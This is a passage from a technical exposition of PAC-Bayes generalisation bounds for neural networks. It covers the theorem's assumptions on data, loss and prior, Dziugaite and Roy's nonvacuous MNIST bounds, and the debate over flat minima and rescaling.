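The theorem also does not cover the network that SGD returned. To keep the divergence finite, we have to spread $Q$ out around $w_T$, and the guarantee then applies to the randomised network. The bound depends heavily on the amount of spread. In one of his examples, Alquier divides the prior's standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ to get the posterior's. For the 600-unit MNIST network, this would make the divergence about 5 nats per parameter, or 2.3 million nats in total, even if training had not moved the weights. The square-root form would then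 bound the error rate at about 460%, which is vacuous. A useful bound requires a much wider posterior, which helps only if large random changes to the weights cause few additional training errors.

The binary KL bound implies that a posterior whose networks memorise random labels must be far from any prior. Suppose both training and test labels are uniformly random over ten classes, so that every predictor has a true risk of exactly 90%, and take any posterior whose networks fit the 50,000 random training labels of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Rearranging the bound gives a lower limit on the posterior's KL divergence from the prior. Since $\mathrm{kl}(0\|0.9)=\ln10\approx2.3$, the divergence must be at least about 115,000 nats, with 95% probability and whatever prior we chose. That is 2.3 nats per image, the information in one label drawn uniformly from ten classes. The argument gives no upper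 limit on the divergence when the labels are true, so we have to measure it.

One could try to fill the gap by modelling SGD itself. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, model stochastic optimisation as minimising the average loss plus a temperature times the KL divergence from the initial distribution. The solution is a Gibbs posterior, and they note that an optimiser of this kind also minimises a PAC-Bayes bound on the test error. If real SGD behaved like this, we could learn much more about it from the theorem, but this is a modelling assumption. The update rule of plain SGD contains only the gradient of the training loss, with no term that penalises distance from the prior.

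## The assumptions: independent data, bounded loss and a prior fixed beforehand

Catoni's theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from $D$, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that nobody used the data to choose $P$. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out that the proof uses all three for a single purpose, which is to limit the number

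$$\xi = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R(w))}.$$

The rest of the proof works for any data, any loss and any prior, even one that depends on the training set. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \le \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\xi}{\lambda}.$$

Under the usual assumptions, $\ln\xi$ is at most $\lambda^2/(8n)$, which gives the last term of Catoni's bound. If one of these assumptions fails, the inequality containing $\xi$ still holds, but $\xi$ may be huge or infinite. Relaxing an assumption requires another upper bound on $\xi$, which is usually larger.

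### Independent examples from one distribution

The proof multiplies $n$ expectations together, a step that relies on the examples being independent. Suppose someone makes ten slightly rotated copies of each of 5,500 labelled images and counts them as 55,000 examples. A predictor that is right by luck on one copy will probably be right on all ten. For a posterior with no training errors and a divergence of 2,400 nats, at $\delta=0.05$, the binary KL bound limits the true risk to 4.3% if $n=55{,}000$, but to 35.5% with the correct $n$ of 5,500. Training on the copies does not invalidate the bound as long as only the originals are counted as examples when computing it.

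The simplest way to handle dependent data is to treat each group of dependent items as one example and average the loss within it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this for text by counting each document as one example. The drawback is a smaller $n$.

The expectations multiply as long as the examples are independent, even if they come from different distributions. If a hospital network contributes 1,000 independent scans from each of five sites, Catoni's bound holds for the average risk over the five sites but gives no separate guarantee for any one of them.

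The guarantee also covers only data drawn from $D$. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* claims validity only for unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose that 90% of the images in deployment follow $D$ and the other 10% are of a kind that never occurred in training. The network might get every unfamiliar image wrong, so a true risk of at most 4% on $D$ implies only that the error rate in deployment is at most $0.9\times 4\%+10\% = 13.6\%$. Even this calculation requires the 10% figure, which nobody can work out from the training set. A test-set bound computed on examples from $D$ has the same limitation.

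Data that arrive in sequence, such as successive sensor readings, are harder to divide into independent groups. A Markov chain is a sequence in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, proved that if the inputs form a stationary chain and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then for any fixed $\lambda<n/10$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

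$$\mathbb{E}_Q R\le\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\gamma}+\frac{2\lambda\left(1+\frac{1}{n\gamma}\right)}{n-10\lambda}.$$

The new quantity $\gamma$, the pseudo-spectral gap, measures how quickly the chain's dependence on its past states decays. It equals 1 for independent data and is close to 0 for a chain that changes very slowly. At a fixed $\lambda$, a gap of 0.1 makes the KL term ten times larger than a gap of 1 does. The constants are also much worse than in the bound for independent data. For a divergence of 2,400 nats and $n=55{,}000$, the last two terms add up to at least 103% even when $\gamma=1$, whereas Catoni's original bound gives 14.8% at the best $\lambda$.

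In practice $\gamma$ is unknown. Earlier bounds for dependent data contained similar constants, whose values users had to assume. Karagulyan and Alquier note that if someone assumes the gap is at least 0.1 when it is really 0.05, the resulting bound is wrong. They therefore estimate the gap from the observed transitions. This works for chains with finitely many states, but the estimate is unreliable if some state is very rare. In their simulations, the bound with the estimated gap was essentially as tight as the bound with the true one. Infinite state spaces require strong extra assumptions, for example that the inputs follow an autoregressive process. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) studies the estimation problem for continuous chains.

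Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, avoid the gap by considering sequences that restart from time to time, independently of everything before, as a queue does whenever it empties. The cycles between restarts are independent of one another. If a cycle lasts $m$ steps on average, $n$ observations count as roughly $n/m$ independent ones, and under a condition on the cycle lengths no estimator can improve on that order. In one of their examples, a customer arrives in each time slot with probability $p$ and takes two slots to serve. At $p=0.4$ the average cycle is three slots, so 55,000 observations count as about 18,000 independent ones.

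Their PAC-Bayes bound uses the observed cycle lengths, so one must know exactly when the restarts happened. It also contains one unknown term, the expected contribution of cycles longer than a chosen cutoff. If long cycles are exponentially rare, this term shrinks like $(\ln n)/n$ and soon becomes negligible beside the main terms, which shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. If the probability of a cycle longer than $t$ falls only like $t^{-1.5}$, the unknown term can be as large as the main terms. It is the same for every predictor, so one can find the $Q$ that minimises the bound without knowing the term's value. But computing a numerical bound on the true risk requires an assumption about long cycles, such as a known maximum length.

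### A bounded loss

Hoeffding's lemma requires a loss with a known range. The 0–1 loss has one, and the theorem covers every $Q$ however we found it, so a bound on the error rate holds even if SGD minimised an unbounded loss. The lemma does not apply if we want to bound that unbounded training loss itself.

That loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The softmax function produces this probability by exponentiating the network's outputs and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. Because $p$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the cross-entropy has no upper limit.

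A fixed predictor might have zero cross-entropy loss on every input except one kind, which turns up once in a million examples. On that kind, it gives the correct label a probability of $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so the loss is a million and the true risk is 1. A training set of 55,000 examples contains no such input about 95% of the time. The empirical risk is then zero, and no calculation on that training set could reveal the problem. This example is extreme, but the definition of cross-entropy allows it.

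The usual way to bound the cross-entropy loss is to set a minimum probability. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* replaces $p$ with $\max(p,p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}=10^{-5}$. The loss then lies between 0 and $\ln(10^5)\approx11.5$, and dividing by the upper limit rescales it to $[0,1]$, the range the theorem requires. Values of $p_{\min}$ above 0.01 distorted the loss and led to a higher training loss.

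Lotfi and colleagues instead smooth the predictions of a language model by mixing them with a uniform distribution over its vocabulary of $V$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$p_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Smoothing keeps every probability at or above $\alpha/V$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a vocabulary of $V=50{,}000$ tokens, this minimum is two in a million, and the loss has a range of about 13 nats. Smoothed probabilities still add up to one, whereas clamped probabilities may not. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.105 nats here. *Bound to Disagree* still used both smoothing and clamping in 2026.

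The range of the loss multiplies the complexity term. At a divergence of 2,400 nats, $n=55{,}000$ and zero training loss, the square-root form gives 14.8% of the range, or 1.70 nats for the clamped cross-entropy. This is vacuous for a two-class problem, because guessing between the labels with equal probability gives a cross-entropy of only $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. The binary KL form gives 0.49 nats, which is still informative. Both bounds apply to the clamped or smoothed predictor, and the original network's cross-entropy could still be infinite.

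Other bounds allow an unbounded loss but restrict how often large values occur. A common condition is that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from the mean are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution. Lotfi and colleagues saw no reason to expect a language model's loss to meet this condition. They also rejected a weaker condition that lets each predictor have its own maximum loss, because for deep networks that maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers.

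Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, tried to train a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by minimising two such bounds, one for sub-Gaussian losses and one based on a more general exponential-moment condition. The bounds stayed at about 5.17 and 5.08 throughout training, more than twice the untrained network's test loss of 2.30, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. A third type of bound requires only that the average squared loss be finite, but the bound includes that average over the true data distribution, which we don't know.

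Their own condition concerns only one side of the distribution. An upper bound on the true risk fails when the training loss is misleadingly low, and a loss that is never negative can't fall far below its mean. They therefore require a constant $K$ such that, for a random loss $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\gamma(\mathbb{E}X-X)}\le e^{\gamma^2K}$$

for every $\gamma$ in a chosen interval (here $\gamma$ is just a number and has nothing to do with the spectral gap). For a non-negative loss with a finite average square such a $K$ always exists, but in practice it has to be estimated from the training data. In the one-in-a-million example the average squared loss is a million, and a sample that misses the rare input gives no hint of this. A condition of this kind may be good enough for designing a training method, but a certificate for the true risk depends on whether the estimate of $K$ can be trusted.

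### A prior fixed beforehand

If $P$ depends on the training set, the proof can't swap the order of its two averages, and the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and $P$ and $Q$ both put all their probability on it. The divergence and the training error are then both zero, so at $\delta=0.05$ the binary KL formula would limit the true risk to 0.02%, but the true risk is 90%.

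The prior can be centred at the random initialisation $w_0$, since $w_0$ doesn't depend on the training data. For each possible $w_0$ the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, so it also holds with at least that probability when $w_0$ is random. This argument fails if the initialisation scheme rescales the weights using a batch of training images, because $w_0$ then depends on the data.

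The choice of the prior's centre strongly affects the bound. In the 600-unit MNIST network, the initial weights $w_0$ have a standard deviation slightly below 0.04. If the prior were centred at zero with standard deviation 0.04, the distance from zero to $w_0$ would add about 180,000 nats to the KL divergence, more than three per training image, even before training began.

Dziugaite and Roy give a further reason, based on symmetry, for centring the prior at the initial weights $w_0$. Reordering the 600 hidden units changes the weight vector but not the network's function. A prior centred at zero treats all 600! orderings alike, so ideally we would spread the posterior over them too. This could reduce the divergence by at most $\ln(600!)\approx3{,}240$ nats, but Dziugaite and Roy found no feasible way to calculate the reduction. Random initialisation picks out one ordering, and SGD probably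 preserves most of that choice. They report that centring the prior at $w_0$ gave much better bounds than centring it at zero.

They still had to choose the prior's variance, and the best value depends on where training ends. They used a union bound, as Langford and Caruana had done before them. Before seeing the data, list the candidate variances $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j=1,2,3,\dots$, each about 1% smaller than the one before. Allow the bound for prior number $j$ to fail with probability

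$$\delta_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2j^2}\,\delta.$$

The sum of $1/j^2$ over all $j$ is $\pi^2/6$, so these probabilities add up to $\delta$. All the bounds therefore hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and we may use the smallest. For prior number $j$, the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ increases by $2\ln j+\ln(\pi^2/6)$. At $j=500$, where the variance is about 0.0007, the increase is 12.9 nats. Dividing by 55,000 examples gives about 0.0002.

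A choice among priors in this way doesn't really relax the assumption. We could instead mix the candidates into a single prior $P=\sum_j\pi_jP_j$, with weights $\pi_j$ fixed in advance. Since the density of $P$ is at least $\pi_j$ times that of $P_j$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_j)+\ln\frac{1}{\pi_j}.$$

The mixture is also a prior fixed beforehand, and it gives a bound no looser than the union bound does. A union bound also covers quantities that are not part of the prior, such as Catoni's $\lambda$.

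The table shows how much various choices loosen the bound if one makes them after seeing the data. The limits are for the binary KL bound with no training errors, $n=55{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of 2,400 nats before the correction.

| Choice made after seeing the data | Cost in nats | Limit on true risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.29 |
| The best of 20 random initialisations | 3.0 | 4.29 |
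| Prior variance number 500 in the list above | 12.9 | 4.31 |
| One of 42 million combinations of settings | 17.6 | 4.32 |
| Any architecture that a fixed code describes in 1,000 bits | 693 | 5.48 |
| One of ten prior variances for each of 471,000 weights | 1,084,500 | 100.0 |

A handful of numbers is therefore cheap to choose, but a separate choice for every weight is not.

There are also ways to use a prior that really does depend on the training set. The most common is to learn it from examples kept apart from those on which the bound is computed, which requires no correction. Another is to learn it from all the examples with an algorithm that is differentially private: replacing one example may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. Rivasplata and colleagues generalise a method that Dziugaite and Roy published in 2018, in which the correction is,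 apart from a term of $\ln2$,

$$\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac4\delta}\ \text{ nats}.$$

With 55,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 6 nats for $\varepsilon=0.01$, 310 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 27,800 for $\varepsilon=1$. The prior can therefore depend somewhat on the training set as a whole, but very little on any one example.

Rivasplata and colleagues also allow the Gibbs posterior $G_\lambda$ to serve as the prior, because changing one training example changes the distribution only slightly. If $Q$ is also $G_\lambda$, the KL divergence is zero and the remaining terms bound the generalisation gap. With $n=55{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 4.3 percentage points at $\lambda=\sqrt n\approx235$, but 43 points at $\lambda=n/10$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the Gibbs posterior follow the training set more closely, so the data-dependent prior adds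 more to the bound.

### Tuning, shared benchmarks and pretrained weights

Data can also influence the prior unintentionally, through hyperparameter tuning. The architecture and the initialisation scale determine $P$, so tuning them on the training set requires a correction to the bound. No correction is needed for tuning the step size, the number of epochs or when training stops, because these affect only $Q$.

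*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* tuned such settings by a grid search and kept the run with the best certificate. According to a footnote, correcting for a search over $C$ combinations adds at most $\ln(C)/30{,}000$ to the right-hand side of the binary KL bound, where 30,000 is the number of MNIST images left after half were used to learn the prior. Even 42 million combinations, far more than the search included, would add only 0.0006. The published certificates omit this correction, so they are slightly too low, but the difference is negligible.

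A grid is easy to count because researchers write it down in advance, but they often look at a result and then think of something new to try. To cover this, we need a list of everything they might have tried, with a share of $\delta$ for each item. A fixed code provides this list by giving each architecture a fraction $2^{-b}$ of $\delta$, where $b$ is the length of its description in bits. With a 1,000-bit description, as in the table, this raises the limit by about 1.2 percentage points, however many architectures the researchers looked at.

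The effect of a whole field reusing the same dataset is harder to quantify. Someone who computes a bound on MNIST today has probably inherited an architecture and an initialisation scale that worked well for others on the same images. Strictly, the prior then depends on the data, and there is no record of the alternatives. If the inherited choices amount to 100 nats, equivalent to picking one option out of about $10^{43}$, the limit in the first row of the table would rise from 4.3% to 4.5%. This estimate is rough because nobody listed the options beforehand, but it suggests that ordinary tuning can't explain a nonvacuous bound with a divergence in the thousands.

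The same allowance would loosen a test-set bound more. With 180 errors on 10,000 test images, the Chernoff limit at $\delta=0.05$ would rise from 2.1% to 4.4%, because the bound's complexity term is only 3 nats before the extra 100 are added. PAC-Bayes bounds with a very small divergence are sensitive for the same reason.

Pretrained weights are a much more serious problem. Centring the prior on a pretrained network is legitimate if the examples used to compute the bound played no part in the pretraining. If they did, the network may have memorised their labels, and the bound can then fail as badly as in the random-label example. A union bound over a short list will not help, because there are far too many possible networks. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in language models, at which a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits about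 its training data.

If the pretraining data included the benchmark's test images but none of the examples used to compute the bound, the bound remains valid, but the reported test error may be too low, which makes the bound look looser than it is. If examples used to compute the bound leaked into the pretraining data, the theorem no longer guarantees the bound, even if the test images did not leak and the test error is low. When the pretraining data are secret, it is safest to compute the bound on examples collected after pretraining ended.

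## Random networks around an SGD solution and flat minima

A useful PAC-Bayes bound for an SGD-trained network needs a wide posterior. Some weights tolerate far more noise than others, so it makes sense to give each weight its own variance. Dziugaite and Roy built on two earlier papers and used gradient descent to find the hundreds of thousands of variances this requires.

### Earlier work on noisy weights

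*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treats learning as a problem of sending a short message. The sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, while the receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by corrections to its outputs. The best network makes the whole message shortest.

Noisy weights can be sent in shorter messages than precise ones. Suppose the sender draws a weight $w$ from $Q$ and encodes it to a fine precision $t$, using a code based on the prior. This takes $-\ln p(w)-\ln t$ nats. Once the receiver has the weights and the corrections, they know the correct outputs, so they can rerun the sender's learning algorithm and recover $Q$. They can then work out the random bits that the sender used to pick $w$, which amount to $-\ln q(w)-\ln t$ nats. These bits can carry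 an extra message, so we subtract their length from that of the encoded weight. The precision $t$ cancels, leaving $\ln(q(w)/p(w))$, whose average over $Q$ is the KL divergence.

Hinton and van Camp trained a mean and a variance for each weight by minimising the squared error plus the KL divergence. They did not calculate a bound on the true risk.

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana bounded the error of a random network made by adding noise to the weights of a trained one. They trained a network with two hidden units and, for each weight separately, found the noise variance that lowered training accuracy by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point. Adding all this noise at once would lower accuracy much more, so they shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total drop in accuracy equalled that fixed amount. Their prior was a Gaussian centred at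 zero. With 100 to 200 training examples, their bounds were nonvacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bound for a single fixed network.

In a large network, almost any single weight can change greatly without affecting the training error, so testing weights one at a time is a poor way to find which ones matter when all of them are noisy.

### The method of Dziugaite and Roy

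Dziugaite and Roy start with a network that SGD has trained, such as the 600-unit MNIST network. They take $Q$ to be a Gaussian with mean $w$ and a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight. At first $w$ is the SGD solution and each variance equals the absolute value of the weight. The prior $P$ is a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights $w_0$, with the same variance $\sigma_0^2$ for every weight. The KL divergence is then the Gaussian formula from the first section, summed over all the weights.

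Next, they adjust $w$, $s$ and $\sigma_0^2$ together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\tilde R(w+\sqrt{s}\,\xi)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+c}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and each entry $\xi_i$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{s_i}$, the standard deviation of the corresponding weight. $\tilde R$ is the average logistic loss on the training set, which is smooth and scaled so that it is never below the 0–1 loss. The small term $c$ accounts for the failure probability and the choice of prior variance. This is the square-root form of the bound. The binary KL form is tighter, but its gradient is almost zero when the bound is close to 100%, which would make it hard to minimise by gradient descent.

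The average over $\xi$ is infeasible to compute exactly, so at each of 200,000 steps Dziugaite and Roy draw one $\xi$, calculate the loss of the perturbed network, and differentiate it with respect to the means and variances. This gives the right gradient on average. If noise on a weight raises the loss, the variance of that noise tends to shrink. Otherwise the KL term pulls the variance towards the prior's.

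To compute the final bound, they return to the 0–1 loss and round the prior variance to a value on the grid that the union bound covers. They estimate the stochastic network's average training error by drawing 150,000 sets of weights from $Q$. A Chernoff bound on the sampling error adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to this estimate. They then put the resulting training error and the KL divergence into the binary KL bound. The PAC-Bayes bound may fail with probability 0.025 and the sampling estimate with probability 0.01, so the result holds with probability at least 0.965.

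### Results on MNIST

The table gives the results for the two-class version of MNIST with 55,000 training images. Errors and bounds are for the stochastic networks, in per cent.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL divergence (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 17.9 |
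| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 18.6 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 20.1 |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2 | 50.3 | vacuous |

With true labels, the bounds are between 16% and 22%, about five to six times the test error. They are loose, but clearly better than the 50% error from guessing. They also grow slowly with network size. The network with two layers of 1,200 units has five times as many parameters as the one with a single layer of 600, but its KL divergence is only two-thirds larger. Later work obtained much tighter bounds, mainly by learning the prior from part of the data.

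We can rework the first row by hand. The small extra terms add about 27 nats to the divergence, so the complexity term is

$$\frac{5{,}144+27}{54{,}999}\approx0.094.$$

The binary KL bound is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|p)\le0.094$. At $p=0.161$,

$$0.028\ln\frac{0.028}{0.161}+0.972\ln\frac{0.972}{0.839}\approx-0.049+0.143=0.094,$$

so the bound is 16.1%. The square-root form gives $0.028+\sqrt{0.094/2}\approx0.245$, or 24.5%. Dziugaite and Roy minimised the looser formula but reported the tighter one.

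By the same calculation, the bound would be 9.0% if the stochastic network made no training errors and the KL divergence stayed the same. If the training error stayed at 2.8%, the divergence would have to fall to about 300 nats, roughly a seventeenth of its actual value, to lower the bound to 5%.

For random labels, Dziugaite and Roy report only the square-root complexity term, which is 135%. Inverting the binary KL would give a bound of about 99%, which is also vacuous for a two-class problem. This is partly due to the optimisation. A posterior equal to the prior would have zero KL divergence and about 50% training error, so its bound would be only slightly above 50%. The optimiser instead stopped at a training error of 11.2% and a divergence of 201,131 nats. Because the true risk is exactly 50% when labels are random, the theorem implies that any posterior with that training error must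 have a divergence of at least about 19,000 nats, roughly a tenth of what the optimiser reached. The optimiser may also have missed better posteriors for the true labels, so the bounds in the table are not necessarily the best this method could give.

### How a flat minimum lowers the KL divergence

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move some distance away from it, and sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Researchers have linked flat minima to good generalisation since the 1990s, using the same message-length argument as Hinton and van Camp. The weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits, because rounding them barely raises the loss.

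In a PAC-Bayes bound, flatness determines how wide the posterior can be. Suppose $P$ is uniform over a region of weight space and $Q$ is uniform over a smaller region inside it. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of the larger region's volume divided by the smaller region's volume. Halving the width of the smaller region in each of $d$ directions adds $d\ln2$ nats, or about 326,000 nats for 471,000 weights.

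For Gaussians, we can work out the best width for each weight. Near a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic. If its second derivative with respect to weight $i$ is $h_i$, independent noise of variance $s_i$ raises the average loss by $\frac12h_is_i$. Catoni's bound is smallest when $\lambda$ times the average loss plus the KL divergence is smallest. If we keep the means fixed, the terms that contain $s_i$ are

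$$\frac{\lambda h_is_i}{2}+\frac12\left(\frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}-\ln s_i\right),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s_i=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1+\lambda h_i\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the loss is flat in the direction of a weight, so that $\lambda h_i\sigma_0^2$ is much less than 1, the weight keeps nearly all of its prior variance and adds almost nothing to the divergence. For $\lambda h_i\sigma_0^2=0.01$, the change in variance adds 0.000025 nats. For $\lambda h_i\sigma_0^2=99$, the variance falls to a hundredth of the prior's, which adds 1.8 nats, about as much as 70,000 of the flat directions. A network can therefore have far more parameters than training examples and still have a small divergence if most directions are flat.

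The 600-unit network's divergence of 5,144 nats is only 0.011 nats per weight. If every weight had the same posterior variance and no mean had moved from its initial value, that variance would have to be about 80% of the prior's. Some weights probably have much less noise than others, but with so small an average divergence, few can have posteriors much narrower than their priors. If every weight had half the prior's standard deviation, the divergence would be about 150,000 nats and the bound would be vacuous.

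Flatness does not lower the part of the KL divergence that depends on how far the means have moved from the initial weights $w_0$, so a very flat minimum far from $w_0$ can still have a large divergence. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) argued on these grounds in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalisation. They used PAC-Bayes to combine sharpness with the norm of the weights.

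### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the usual definitions of flatness depend on how we parameterise the network. For a ReLU unit, $\max(0,az)=a\max(0,z)$ for every positive $a$. If we adjust the biases to match, we can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by $a$ and divide those in the next layer by $a$ without changing the network's outputs or its true risk.

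Take a network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, and one training example with $x=y=1$. For positive weights, half the squared error is $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $w_1w_2=1$. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, measures curvature. At the minimum $w_1=a$, $w_2=1/a$, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/a^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is $a^2+1/a^2$. This equals 2 at $a=1$ and about 100 at $a=10$, although the function is the same.

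Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent one whose largest curvature is as high as we like. Another common measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. We can make this rise large by shrinking the first layer until the point where all its weights are zero lies within that distance, because the network's output is constant at that point. If we instead measure flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays low, that volume is infinite for every minimum, because the region extends along the curve of equivalent weights.

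The KL divergence has the same problem when the prior stays fixed. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with the same one-unit network, a standard deviation for each weight equal to its absolute value, and a prior centred at zero. If we take both weights equal to 1 and a prior variance of 1, and then rescale the posterior by $a$, the divergence is

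$$a^2+\frac{1}{a^2}-1.$$

The divergence is 1 nat at $a=1$ and 99 nats at $a=10$, even though random networks drawn from the two posteriors compute the same functions with the same probabilities. It grows because we rescale the posterior but leave the prior's scale for the weights fixed. If we rescaled the prior in the same way, the divergence would not change, as Dinh and colleagues acknowledge.

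PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid despite this, though at $a=10$ the bound is much looser than necessary. The objection is to using sharpness, or a single value of the KL divergence, to explain why one network generalises better than another.

Although rescaling can make a flat solution arbitrarily sharp, *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) notes that it cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, because the largest curvature reaches its minimum when the weights of the two layers are equal in size. In the one-unit example this minimum is 2. Dinh and colleagues' construction therefore shows that sharp solutions can generalise, but it does not show that flat solutions can fail to generalise.

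### Minimising over rescalings

The rescaled posteriors all represent the same random functions, so we can compute the bound with the one that has the smallest KL divergence. This choice needs no correction because the theorem holds for every $Q$ simultaneously. In the one-unit example, we choose $a=1$.

Rouchouse and colleagues do this for whole networks, with a separate factor for each hidden unit. The factor multiplies the unit's incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weights. A prior centred at zero penalises large weights, so the best factor balances the incoming and outgoing sides. If a unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights, the average squares of the weights should have the same sum on each side. Their algorithm adjusts one unit at a time with an exact formula, repeating until the factors settle. They proved that it converges to the only minimum.

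The experiments applied rescaling to fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and to a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million parameters and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically made the KL divergence about four times smaller and the bound about two times smaller, as expected when the bound scales with the square root of the KL divergence. Some vacuous bounds became nonvacuous.

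These bounds were loose to begin with. In the MNIST experiments, the prior's standard deviation was 1 and the posterior's was 0.03 for every weight, so even a weight with mean zero added 3.0 nats to the KL divergence. A network with 25,000 parameters therefore started with at least 75,000 nats, more than fourteen times the total for Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network. The convergence proof also requires a prior centred at zero, whereas Dziugaite and Roy centred theirs at $w_0$. Any rescaling still gives a valid bound with their prior, but the algorithm may not find the best rescaling.

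Even the best fixed rescaling factors may not remove all the looseness caused by rescaling. Rouchouse and colleagues show that one could instead compute the divergence between distributions over products of weights along paths through the network. Rescaling does not change these products, and together with the signs of the weights they determine the network's function. This divergence is never larger than the one obtained with the best rescaling, but it is impractical to calculate because products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian and paths that share a weight are not independent.

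### Evidence on flatness since the objection

Some measures of flatness are unaffected by rescaling. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives one for a single chosen layer. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all equivalent weight vectors as one point and measures curvature there. For squared loss and a network that fits its training data exactly, Miyagawa proves that if a version of SGD defined on these points is stable near a solution, the total curvature is at most $2B/\eta$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ the step size. Smaller batches and larger steps therefore lower the limit on curvature. Bounding the true risk takes further assumptions, including that the training inputs cover the data distribution closely enough.

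Flat solutions can also generalise badly. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows this for stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is a convex function of the weights and so has no bad local minima. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* proves that flatness alone doesn't ensure generalisation for two-layer ReLU networks with a single input. But in its experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to flat solutions that generalise badly, especially when there were many training examples.

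The relationship between flatness and generalisation across many trained networks depends heavily on how one measures flatness. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, cite a study by Jiang and colleagues of over 10,000 networks. Two measures in that study combined sharpness and weight norm in a fixed formula, and their rank correlations with the generalisation gap were only 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

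Cheng and colleagues measure sharpness and complexity separately. They take pairs of networks in which one is both flatter and less complex than the other, and count how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. To limit the effect of rescaling, they make the size of each perturbation proportional to the weight. With well-chosen measures, sharpness and complexity together explained the gaps in many of their settings, though some cases remained unexplained. Sharpness measured with fairly large perturbations often worked much better than the curvature at the minimum. This fits the PAC-Bayes argument, in which the posterior's noise has a definite width and the loss must stay low across it.

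### What the bound certifies

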